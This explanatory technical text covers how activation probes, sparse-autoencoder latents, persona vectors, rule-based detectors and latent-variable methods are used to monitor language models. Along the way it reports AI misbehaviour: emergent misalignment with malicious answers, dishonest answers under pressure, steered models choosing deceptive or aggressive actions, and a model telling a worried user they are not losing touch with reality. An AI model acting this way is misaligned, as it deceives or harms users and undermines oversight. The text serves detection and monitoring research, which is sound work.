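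PCA is also a popular way to reduce thousands of coordinates to a few dozen. A common rule is to keep enough components to cover 99% of the variance. Because of these large values, applying that rule to the raw Qwen activations would keep one component and discard nearly everything that depends on the text.

### Three ways to fit the weights

The simplest classifier uses the difference between the two class means as its weights:

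$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0,$$

where $\mu_1$ is the average feature vector in the state and $\mu_0$ the average in normal operation. It requires no optimisation and ignores how the features vary together.

The *linear discriminant* corrects for this with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair within a class:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

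If the features follow normal distributions with the same covariance in both classes, no other classifier ranks cases better.

*Logistic regression* makes no such assumption about the features. It models the probability of the state as $1/(1+e^{-(w^\top x+b)})$ and chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a case in the state and −1 for a normal one. The first term penalises wrong and hesitant predictions, and the second penalises large weights. The second term, called $L_2$ regularisation, is indispensable here. Without it, the fit would forever increase any weights that separate the training cases perfectly, and such weights are easy to find among thousands of features. Bajwa and Poesio used $\lambda = 10$ on standardised activations.

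A small example shows what the covariance contributes. Take two features, each with variance 1, whose correlation is 0.9. The state raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the mean difference is $(1, 0)$. For any weights $w$, the separation between the classes in standard deviations is

$$d = \frac{w^\top(\mu_1-\mu_0)}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}},$$

and for normally distributed features the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because AUROC compares two random scores, and their difference has twice the variance of one.

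Using the mean difference as weights gives $d = 1$ and an AUROC of 0.76. For the discriminant,

$$w = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.9\\ -0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The score $x_1 - 0.9x_2$ still rises by 1 in the state, but its variance is only $1 + 0.81 - 1.62 = 0.19$. Its standard deviation is therefore 0.44, which gives $d = 2.29$ and an AUROC of 0.95.

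The second feature is useless by itself, with an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but it helps because it predicts most of the variation in the first feature that is unrelated to the state. Suppose the first feature is 1.2 in two replies. If the second is 1.3, we would expect the first to be about 1.17 without the state, so 1.2 is not unusual. If the second is 0.2, we would expect only 0.18, and the excess of about 1 matches the amount the state adds.

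Standardising the features would not have achieved this, since both already have unit variance. Using PCA and keeping only the first component would have discarded nearly all the signal. That component is the sum of the two features, which accounts for 95% of their variance but has an AUROC of only 0.64. The difference between them accounts for the other 5% and has an AUROC of 0.94.

The gain depends on the correlation staying the same after training. If it fell to zero, the same weights would give an AUROC of 0.70, worse than ignoring the second feature. The correlation also has to be estimated from data, and for vectors of 4,096 numbers $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With fewer examples than features, the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant to its diagonal, which moves the solution partway towards the plain mean difference.

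The example also suggests why the best direction for detecting a state may be a poor one for inducing it. Adding $(1, -0.9)$ to the activations would push the second feature down, which the state itself never does. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression detected deception and high stakes best on new data, while the mean difference steered them best, but they found the reverse for sycophancy. They measured steering by the model's yes-or-no answer about a transcript. On new data, the replies the model wrote under steering mostly changed little.

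### Setting the threshold

A fitted classifier produces a score, so using it to raise an alarm requires a threshold. The usual method is to score normal cases held out from the fitting and set the threshold so that only the tolerated share of them exceeds it. For a false positive rate of 1%, a hundred normal cases are far too few, because the threshold would depend on a single case. Even with a thousand, only about ten exceed the threshold, and chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from roughly 0.5% to 1.5%.

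A classifier with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at a strict threshold. The discriminant in the example has an AUROC of 0.95 but would catch only 49% of cases at a 1% false positive rate, and the mean difference would catch 9%. Real results are similar. McKenzie and colleagues' attention classifier had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but on the test data their best classifier caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate. The best language model they used as a monitor caught 55%. They conclude that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, and suggest using the classifier as a first filter that takes little compute.

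A score of 0.9 from logistic regression means a 90% chance that the system is in the state only if the state is as common in use as it was in training. If half the training examples were positive and the real rate is 1%, the odds of 9 to 1 become 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%.

### Raw activations, SAE latents or summary statistics

So far the inputs have been raw activations. They contain everything the model has available at that point, but a person can learn very little about what the classifier has found by looking at the thousands of small weights it assigns to them.

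Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to give classifiers inputs that people can interpret. Each latent has a direction in activation space and is zero for most tokens, and a researcher can look up the texts that activate it most. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether these inputs also make classifiers better, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task they kept the latents whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression. When they selected the method that did best on validation data, adding SAE classifiers to the options slightly lowered average performance on the test data. Adding them gave no average gain with scarce or unbalanced data either, and with mislabelled or shifted data, logistic regression on raw activations usually did better than SAE classifiers.

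*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) trained a linear classifier on all 256 dimensions of a physics model. The classifier predicted errors in a particle's reconstructed direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single SAE latent passed validation for that task.

SAE latents do help show what a classifier relies on. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, the classifier had to detect the phrase "living room". The eight selected latents included one for mentions of living rooms and another for scientific equipment. A language model ranked the latents by relevance, and keeping only the top one improved performance on shifted data. The same method worked in one of the other two tasks they tried.

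A latent found by one sparse autoencoder (SAE) may be missing from another trained on the same model. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starts and ranked the latents by how much deleting each one harmed the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run. This happened because of very large activations, whose dominant direction each SAE rebuilt from a different set of latents. When they removed that direction before training, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the affected models. Classifiers usually select latents by how well they separate two classes, so they may not select the same unstable ones. Still, anyone who builds a monitor on particular latents should keep the exact SAE they came from.

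Summary statistics reduce each case to quantities such as the length of the activation vector or its variation from token to token. A classifier trained on a few such quantities needs far fewer labelled examples than one trained on thousands of coordinates. Some statistics, such as variation over time, also capture information that averaging loses. For instance, a model stuck in a loop might repeat nearly the same activations. Summary statistics can also be large. The covariance pooling in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) records how every pair of coordinates varies together across tokens, which produces millions of values for a vector of 4,096 numbers.

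Regularised logistic regression on raw activations is the sensible default if accuracy is the goal and there are a few hundred examples. SAE latents are worth adding when someone has to explain why the classifier raised an alarm.

### Learning from a few positive examples

For the states that matter most, there may be only a few confirmed cases alongside thousands of normal ones. To study this imbalance, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained classifiers to detect spam on Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers given under pressure on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For each number of positive examples, they compared training on an equal number of negatives with training on all available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). They repeated each comparison with ten random selections of data.

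With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best classifiers by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007. This may be because the sampling error in each coordinate of the mean difference has a variance proportional to $1/n_1 + 1/n_0$, where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, this sum is 0.4. Increasing the negatives to 1,750 lowers it to 0.2, which halves the variance and shrinks the typical error by about 30%. With a hundred of each, the error is already small.

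Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write additional spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of spam examples this way raised the AUROC of the five best classifiers by 0.026, about as much as doubling the real ones would have. Tripling the number gave the best average performance across all 13 classifiers. Performance dropped when the number was increased ten or twenty times, probably because the classifiers began to learn the style of the generated messages.

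These results are encouraging for spam, a concept that language models know well, but they are weaker evidence that the approach would work for a failure nobody has seen before. The experiments included only cases where the model knew the right answer, which makes the task cleaner than it would be in practice. On text messages rather than emails, the extra negatives no longer clearly helped. With one to ten positives, AUROC rose by 0.012, but detection at a 1% false positive rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. The averages also cover the five classifiers that performed best, and someone with three real cases would not know in advance which those are.

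A handful of positive examples may be enough to fit a classifier, but it is too few to tell whether the classifier works. Suppose three real cases are left for testing and the classifier catches all three. A classifier that misses 63% of cases would still do that about one time in twenty.

### Persona vectors

When a state is something the model can act out on request, researchers can generate as many positives as they like. A *persona vector* is a difference-of-means direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a pipeline that needs only the trait's name and a description. It writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, has the model answer questions under both, and subtracts the average activations. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the direction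 for trait $t$ at layer $l$ as

$$v_{t,l} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x\in D_t^+} h_l(x) - \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x\in D_t^-} h_l(x),$$

where $D_t^+$ and $D_t^-$ are the responses with and without the trait, and $h_l(x)$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ averaged over the tokens of response $x$. The projection of a new activation vector on $v_{t,l}$ then serves as a score for the trait.

Anthropic tested this projection score with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. Before the model began to answer, the score was already higher for prompts that led to evil, sycophantic or invented answers. A monitor could therefore act before the user sees any of the answer.

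It is less certain how far this applies to ordinary use, because the prompts differed in how strongly they asked for the trait. A projection that only reflected the instruction would also predict the answers. *Neural Transparency* (2025) has the same limitation. It generated five system prompts at each of five levels of a trait and found that the scores rose roughly in line with the level, but the level was the one written into the prompt, not a rating of the model's replies. The relationship was notably weak for hallucination, which matters because models usually invent facts without being asked to. A more demanding test would keep the prompt fixed and check whether the projection separates good replies from bad ones.

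The method also fails when a model will not act out the trait. Zeng and colleagues tried 53 traits in two models, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to write any examples of "evil", which left the positive set empty. They had to obtain the direction from a fine-tuned variant of the model and transfer it. Other traits posed the opposite problem. The models already showed all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being goal-oriented, so adding the vectors changed little. To detect impairment, one would want to know whether the projection falls when such a trait disappears, and Zeng and colleagues only tested adding vectors. (The Assistant Axis, a direction for a model's default character as a whole, comes from a latent-variable method.)

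### The misaligned persona feature

Persona vectors require someone to name the trait first. With *emergent misalignment*, nobody would have known which trait to name. Models fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning to look for the cause.

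Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They then ran the original model and fine-tuned versions of it on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose from the original model to the fine-tuned ones. From the top 1,000, they selected the latents that most increased misalignment when added to the original model, allowing no more than 10% of the answers to become incoherent. The ten that remained also reduced misalignment when subtracted from the fine-tuned models. The researchers then read the texts that activated each of the ten.

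The strongest latent, which the researchers named "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the other latents responded to sarcasm. Their explanation is that the model learned many characters from its original training data, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other behaviours.

The increase in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones across the study's fine-tuning data sets. However, the researchers had picked this latent out of 2.1 million partly because it increased greatly in some of the same models, which makes the separation weaker evidence. The steering results are better evidence, since steering a latent that merely accompanied misalignment would not induce it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter,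 Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support. It compares four open-weight models before and after misalignment training and finds increases in features for deception, sarcasm and personas used to get around safety training. Steering a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned.

In models trained on mixtures of good and bad data, the latent became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only once bad data made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. The researchers suggest using such features as an early warning. However, each mixture produced a separate model, so the experiment doesn't show that a model with a more active latent will later misbehave.

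The study also compared several latents with several kinds of misbehaviour. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had a more active "sarcasm in fiction" latent and gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. The models' internal profiles only partly matched their behavioural profiles, and this comparison used one model per data set. The researchers acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could grade it reliably, and compared models before and after a brief fine-tuning run.

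### Combining detectors into a profile or a rule

Some states are easier to define as a combination of scores from several detectors than to learn as one category. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) used logical rules to combine detectors for 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, pretending to be human, or discussing tax. For each element, they generated a few hundred short texts, told the model to think about the element while revising each text, and recorded activations as it wrote. They used the outputs of the attention blocks across a range of middle and later layers. With these, the method caught 95.5% of misuse on average, compared with 82.3% when it used values from inside the feedforward blocks.

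A small recurrent network, which reads tokens in order and keeps a running memory, gives each element a probability. An element counts as present if its probability passes its threshold anywhere in a chosen window, usually the whole conversation. The rule for tax scams is *threaten AND taxation*. The rule for phishing is *create content* AND any of *click*, *provide information* or *personal information*. For a graded score, the system takes the geometric mean of the required elements' probabilities, so a missing element pulls the whole score down. For example, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give only 0.22.

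The test used nine kinds of misuse and, for each, 500 harmless conversations on related subjects. On Mistral-7B, GAVEL's average AUROC was 0.99, compared with 0.97 for a classifier trained directly on the nine categories. The difference in false alarms was larger, with the direct classifier flagging 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing and GAVEL flagging almost none.

GAVEL did worse on some ordinary chats, flagging 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, compared with 0.8% from a collection of everyday dialogues. The UltraChat rate would be far too high for blocking conversations automatically. The rules may be partly responsible. The rule for election propaganda is just *create content AND electoral politics*, which also describes a neutral article about a campaign. Misuse may also have been easier to detect in the tests than it would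 be with real users, because GPT-4.1 generated both the training texts and the misuse test conversations.

Requiring several detectors to fire together reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. If two detectors err independently, and each fires wrongly in 10% of conversations and catches 90% of real cases, requiring both reduces false alarms to 1% but catches only 81% of real cases. Accepting any one of several detectors catches more real cases but raises more false alarms. The rule for romance scams accepts any of eight elements for one of its conditions, and with the same independent 10% error rate, at least one of the eight would fire wrongly in 57% of conversations.

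GAVEL's detectors also learn each element separately but must recognise several at once. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear classifiers and SAEs both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. Rozenfeld and colleagues report that in 54% of dialogues, several elements were above threshold on at least one token. The detectors can therefore fire together, but some of those detections may have been wrong.

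A rule could also detect the looping chatbot from the first section: *copying is high AND NOT request is high*. It would flag both looping exchanges but not the song's chorus, as subtracting the two features did. In a weighted sum, a very strong copying signal can make up for a borderline request signal, but setting the weights requires labelled loops. The rule requires only a detector for each feature and someone who already knows how the features combine to indicate looping.

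## Finding latent variables that link activations to behaviour

Rules and labelled classifiers both require a researcher to name the state first. Often the researcher has only a set of behavioural scores for each reply, such as the presence or absence of 21 symptoms, and doesn't know which scores go together or which internal features accompany them. Researchers can use latent-variable analysis to look for both at once.

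When behaviour is described by a profile of scores instead of a single label, the scores need weights as well as the internal features. Fitting a separate classifier for each score would avoid this, but it would not reveal that, for example, four out of ten scores rise and fall together because of one underlying condition. Combining scores can also average out some of an automated judge's random mistakes, although the extra weights make it easier to fit noise.

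### Partial least squares and canonical correlation

As in the first section, table $X$ holds the internal features of each reply, $p$ of them, and table $Y$ its $q$ behavioural scores, here with every column standardised. Weights $a$ and $b$ turn each reply into an internal score, its entry in $Xa$, and a behavioural score, its entry in $Yb$. *Partial least squares* (PLS), in the version that treats both tables alike, chooses the weights that give the greatest covariance:

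$$\max_{a,b}\ \text{cov}(Xa, Yb) \quad \text{with } \lVert a\rVert = \lVert b\rVert = 1.$$

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) chooses the weights that give the greatest correlation:

$$\max_{a,b}\ \text{corr}(Xa, Yb) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma_{XY}\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_X a}\,\sqrt{b^\top\Sigma_Y b}},$$

where $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are the covariance matrices within each table and $\Sigma_{XY}$ holds the covariances between them. Covariance equals correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so PLS favours combinations that vary a lot, while CCA ignores how much they vary.

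To fit PLS, researchers compute $X^\top Y$, which measures how each internal feature varies with each behavioural score. The singular value decomposition of this matrix gives pairs of weight vectors, ordered by covariance. *Neural Basis of Internal Attention in Adults with Pure and Comorbid ADHD* used this procedure to relate brain activity in four task conditions to three behavioural scores. CCA first transforms the features within each table so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then applies the same decomposition. Both methods yield at most as many pairs as there are columns in the table with fewer columns.

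The two methods can rank the same pairs differently. Suppose the chatbot's copying and request features have a correlation of 0.9, while two behavioural scores, reply length and the share of questions left unanswered, are uncorrelated. The sum of the features has a correlation of 0.5 with reply length, their difference has a correlation of 0.8 with the share of unanswered questions, and neither correlates with the other score.

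| Internal combination | Behavioural score | Standard deviation of the combination | Correlation | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying plus request | Reply length | 1.38 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Copying minus request | Unanswered questions | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

PLS ranks the link with reply length first, while CCA ranks the loop first. A researcher who kept only the first PLS pair would have a detector of long replies. The huge values that Delisle and Tan found in raw activations increase this risk. Standardising each coordinate helps, but coordinates that vary together can still dominate.

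### Reading the result and scoring a new reply

Researchers usually interpret a pair through its *loadings*, the correlations between each original variable and the score for its table. *A multidimensional investigation of sleep and biopsychosocial profiles with associated neural signatures*, which applied CCA to sleep and behavioural measures, explains that loadings show each measure's contribution independently of the others. This is useful when measures overlap, because their weights can be large and hard to interpret.

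But loadings can also mislead. In the example, copying and request each have a loading of 0.97 on their sum. On their difference, copying has a loading of 0.22 and request −0.22, although these two features determine that score completely. Discarding features with small loadings would therefore discard the loop detector. It is safer to look at both weights and loadings, then read the replies with the highest and lowest scores.

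To score a new reply, the researcher standardises its features with the means and standard deviations from the training data and applies the saved weights. Suppose copying is 0.9 standard deviations above average and request is 0.1 below. The difference between them is 1.0, and dividing it by 0.45, the standard deviation of such differences, gives a score of 2.2. Multiplying this score by the correlation of 0.8 gives a predicted share of unanswered questions 1.8 standard deviations above average. The calculation uses no behavioural scores, so a monitor can make it before anyone has judged the reply.

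For a yes-or-no decision, a logistic regression can be fitted to the latent scores of labelled replies. It has two or three weights instead of thousands, so a few dozen labelled replies may be enough, because the latent variables have already been estimated from unlabelled replies. This works only if the latent variables include the state of interest. A rare failure may contribute so little to the overall covariance or correlation that it appears in none of the leading pairs.

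### Strong correlations from pure noise

CCA searches through every possible combination on both sides, so it finds strong correlations even when there is nothing to find. For $n$ cases of pure noise, the largest canonical correlation is approximately

$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p}{n}\left(1-\frac{q}{n}\right)} + \sqrt{\frac{q}{n}\left(1-\frac{p}{n}\right)}.$$

With 100 cases, 50 internal features and 10 behavioural scores, this gives a correlation of $\sqrt{0.5\times0.9}+\sqrt{0.1\times0.5}$, or about 0.89. The correlation in actual draws is usually slightly lower. On fresh data, the same weights would give a correlation of around zero.

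| Cases | Cases per feature, counting both tables | Largest correlation in pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.89 |
| 300 | 5 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 167 | 0.10 |

A perfect correlation is guaranteed when the two tables together have at least as many features as there are cases. With the 4,096 raw coordinates of a small Llama model and ten behavioural scores, this happens for any data set of up to 4,106 replies.

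### Sample sizes in brain–behaviour research

Neuroscientists have used these methods for years to link brain scans to behaviour, often with too few people. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, found that a typical study had about five cases per feature. In the table above, pure noise at that ratio gives a correlation of 0.57.

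Helmer and colleagues generated artificial data with a known link between the two tables and checked how well CCA and PLS recovered it. With small samples, both methods overestimated the strength of the link, and cross-validation underestimated it by a similar amount. Both methods also got the weights wrong. CCA's weights changed almost completely from one sample to the next when the true correlation was 0.3. PLS's weights could be quite stable but still wrong, because they were biased towards the direction of greatest variance within each table. Finding the same PLS pattern in two samples is therefore weak evidence that the pattern is related to behaviour.

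Helmer and colleagues found the same trends in real data from two brain-imaging collections. About 1,000 people were too few for a stable mapping between brain and behaviour, while 20,000 were enough.

The true links are also weak. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) correlated single brain measures with single behavioural measures in 3,928 children. The median correlation was 0.01 in absolute size, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. With 25 people, about the median size of a neuroimaging study, chance could move a correlation by 0.52 in either direction. Even with nearly 2,000 people in each half of the data, only 25% of the statistically significant links were also significant in the other half. Stricter significance thresholds made replication less likely, because in small samples the correlations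 that pass them are mostly ones inflated by chance.

Marek and colleagues found multivariate methods more robust than single correlations. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, defend multivariate studies with fewer people. The choice of behavioural scores also matters. *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships* applied CCA and PLS to more than 9,000 children. The leading latent variable linking cortical thickness to cognitive test scores was stable and reproducible. The one linking cortical thickness to a checklist of behavioural problems was statistically significant but not consistently reproducible.

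Several remedies carry over to neural networks:

- Reduce the number of features before fitting, for instance with PCA, while checking that the discarded components do not contain the state.
- Add a constant to the diagonals of $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ in CCA, as with the linear discriminant. As the constant grows, the solution approaches that of PLS.
- Refit on resampled data to see which weights persist, and test the correlation on held-out cases and against data with the rows of $Y$ shuffled.
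- Estimate the required sample size beforehand. Helmer and colleagues published software for this, and the requirement rises with the number of features and falls with the strength of the link.

Researchers who study language models have two advantages over brain researchers. Recording another thousand replies is cheap, while brain scanning costs about $1,000 an hour, according to Marek and colleagues. They can also induce large differences between cases, and Marek and colleagues note that effects are larger in brain studies of lesions, interventions or changes within one person.

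However, many replies can still amount to few independent cases, as in the lesion data from Roll and colleagues. Their data cover 360 combinations of model, layer and severity. If each combination were one case, pairing 21 symptom rates with 50 internal features would again give about five cases per feature (360 cases for 71 features in total), and noise alone could produce a correlation of about 0.59.

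### Joint fits and one-sided fits in language models

Three language-model studies address parts of this problem, but none uses PLS or CCA to derive a latent variable from internal and behavioural records together. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer et al., 2026) measured the structure of each kind of record separately and compared them. *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2025) learned internal features from labelled sentences and then tested their effect on behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) derived a direction from activations recorded during role-play and tested whether it predicted and controlled harmful replies.

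| Study | Source of the internal structure | Role of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Schiekiera and colleagues | Activations for 5,000 nouns | Compared with the internal structure, then used to predict it |
| Lee and colleagues | Activations for sentences labelled by symptom | Tested afterwards, by steering |
| Lu and colleagues | Activations from role-play and ordinary answers | Used to select role-play examples, then tested afterwards |

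A one-sided fit uses activations alone to set the direction, so overfitting to the behavioural data cannot inflate the direction's apparent link to behaviour. But the direction may miss the internal variation that matters most for behaviour, which a joint fit is designed to find.

### How much behaviour reveals about activations

Schiekiera and colleagues asked how well a model's answers about words reveal how similar its activations for those words are. They tested eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in two tasks. In the forced-choice task, the model picked the two words most related to a given word from a list of 16 others. They arranged the lists so that each word was compared once with every other. In the free-association task, the model named any five associated words, over 126 repetitions.

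Two words count as behaviourally similar if they produce similar patterns of answers, and internally similar if their activation vectors point in similar directions. The researchers computed both similarities for 500,000 pairs of words and correlated them. This avoids having to match individual activations to individual answers.

The average correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association, although the two tasks yielded almost the same number of usable answers per word. The researchers attribute the difference to the answer format. Forced choice draws every answer from the same fixed set, so any two words can be compared directly, while free answers overlap too little for that. A behavioural profile for a latent-variable analysis might therefore work better if it used fixed questions and fixed answer options rather than scores from open-ended text.

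The correlation of 0.43 is well below the 0.74 correlation between the target model's activation structure and the average activation structure of the other seven models. In a regression tested on words held out from fitting, two older language tools and the other models' activations together explained 56.9% of the variation in internal similarity. Adding both kinds of behaviour raised this to 58.7%. Most of the information in behaviour was therefore common to language models in general. The gain was larger in some conditions, reaching 15.9 percentage points for Gemma-2-9b when each word's activations were averaged over 50 natural sentences.

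A state detector depends on the part that is specific to one model at one time, and this experiment suggests that this part will be small. The evidence is only indirect, because the meanings of common nouns are a stable property of a model, and an impaired state might disturb activations and answers much more.

### Twelve symptom units

Lee and colleagues started from the network theory of mental disorders, which holds that symptoms cause one another rather than all coming from a single hidden illness. For example, guilt leads to low mood, which leads to hopelessness, and the person becomes trapped in a loop that outlasts whatever started it. The researchers looked for a similar loop in twelve language models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families.

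The study covered twelve symptoms in six opposed pairs: depressed and manic mood, low self-esteem and grandiosity, negativity and positivity bias, guilt and lack of remorse, risk-aversion and risk-seeking, and self-harm and hostility. Language models then wrote sentences that expressed, acknowledged, analysed or denied each symptom. Sentences that expressed or acknowledged a symptom counted as positive examples, and two other models had to agree on the labels.

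An ordinary sparse autoencoder might have no latent for a chosen symptom, so the researchers added a classifier to one. For a sentence whose activations average to $x$, the network computes latents $z = \text{ReLU}(xW)$, which sets negative values to zero, and a reconstruction $\hat{x} = zU$. The first twelve entries of $xW$ also give the predicted probabilities of the symptoms, $\hat{y}_j = \sigma((xW)_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training minimises

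$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \text{BCE}(y,\hat{y}) + \frac{1}{d^+}\sum_{k=1}^{d^+} z_k\lVert U_k\rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second is the logistic regression loss on the twelve labels $y$, and the third penalises using many of the $d^+$ latents at once. Because the classifier and the latents share the same weights, latent $j$ is active exactly when the classifier gives symptom $j$ a probability above one half. Its direction $U_j$ can then be used for steering. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.83 to 1.00 across four layers of the network.

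These labels describe sentences the model reads. They show that the activations contain information about guilt in a text, but do not show whether the model itself is in a guilty or otherwise unusual state. To study the model's own state, the researchers ran a task with 50 steps. At each step, the model answered 30 questions about itself, such as "Are you generally sad and depressed?" For each question, the prompt included the other 29 questions with the model's answers from the previous step, but never its earlier answer to that question. During the first 25 steps, the researchers steered one symptom while the model answered the four questions closest to it. They did not steer during the remaining 25 steps.

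Steering one symptom gradually activated others, mainly within the same group (depression or mania), and many stayed active after the steering ended. A causal-discovery algorithm also found dense loops within each group and few links between the two. In larger models, the activity spread more and lasted longer.

The units also affected decisions outside the questionnaire. In simulated counselling and a resource-sharing game, steering towards negativity bias made the model choose fewer helpful actions and more aggressive, deceptive, apologetic and avoidant ones. Steering towards guilt or depressed mood changed its choices in similar ways, while steering towards positivity bias had roughly the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the directions influence more than vocabulary.

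The evidence for a self-sustaining internal loop is much weaker. When the steering stopped, the gloomy answers were still in the prompt, and a model that continues text consistently will produce more of them. Lee and colleagues call this explanation semantic coherence and argue against it with another experiment. They gave models a set of answers that expressed either many related symptoms or a single symptom, with similar total activation, and then told the models to respond normally. The sets with many symptoms were harder to override. If coherence were responsible, they argue, the single-symptom sets should have been harder to override, because they were more coherent. However, most models below 4 billion parameters did find the single-symptom sets harder to override. Larger models followed the instruction better overall, but the gap between the two conditions grew with size.

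Another difference between the sets could explain the result. The sets with many symptoms came from steps 25 and 50 of the task, after the model had rewritten its answers dozens of times. The single-symptom sets came from step 1, with steering on every answer. Answers that last 25 steps without steering have been selected for being ones that models tend to continue. A fairer control would put the single-symptom answers through the same number of rewrites.

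Lee and colleagues accept that the models may be matching patterns from their training text, but regard this as compatible with their account, since those patterns might include the way symptoms sustain one another. They reject the objection that the model is simply playing a depressed or manic character, mainly because "persona" is hard to turn into a testable claim. However, this objection is a serious problem for their causal analysis, which assumes that no hidden variable influences several symptoms at once. If the model adopts a depressed character, that character could produce all six depressive symptoms without any of them causing another. The instructions may encourage this, because they state that the model is capable of subjective experience and must describe it. Lee and colleagues do not claim that models suffer or have disorders in a clinical sense, and their method does not test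 whether human symptoms are the right units for analysing a neural network.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues developed a way to measure a character by starting from 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive, and looking for the main ways in which they differ. Persona vectors instead start from one named trait. The study used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

For each role, the researchers combined five system prompts with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. A language model judged whether each answer fully adopted the role, partly adopted it or ignored it, and the researchers discarded those that ignored it. They then averaged the activations separately over the full and partial role-play answers to get vectors for each role. It took between 4 and 19 principal components to explain 70% of the variance in these vectors.

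The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end, and bard, ghost and leviathan were at the other. The models' ordinary answers were close to the professional end. The researchers therefore defined the *Assistant Axis* directly, as the average activation in ordinary answers minus the average of the vectors for full role-play. In the middle layer, its cosine similarity to the first component was above 0.71. They recommend the direct definition because the first component may represent something different in another model.

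The axis is a latent variable in the broad sense that it summarises a difference across hundreds of roles in one number. It leaves out a lot, since all the components from the role-play data together explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations from ordinary chats. The rest probably reflects subject matter and wording.

The drift experiments used conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the users. The position on the axis stayed in the normal range during coding and writing help. It moved away from the Assistant end when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its consciousness. In one such conversation, Qwen told a user whose family was worried about them, "You're not losing touch with reality."

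The model's position on the axis closely followed the latest user message, although "drift" may suggest a condition that builds up by itself. A numerical summary of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next position, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous position. The position may therefore be more a reaction to what the user has just written than a lasting state of the model, although the user's message also depends on the conversation so far. A monitor that reads only the user's messages could therefore predict much of this internal measurement.

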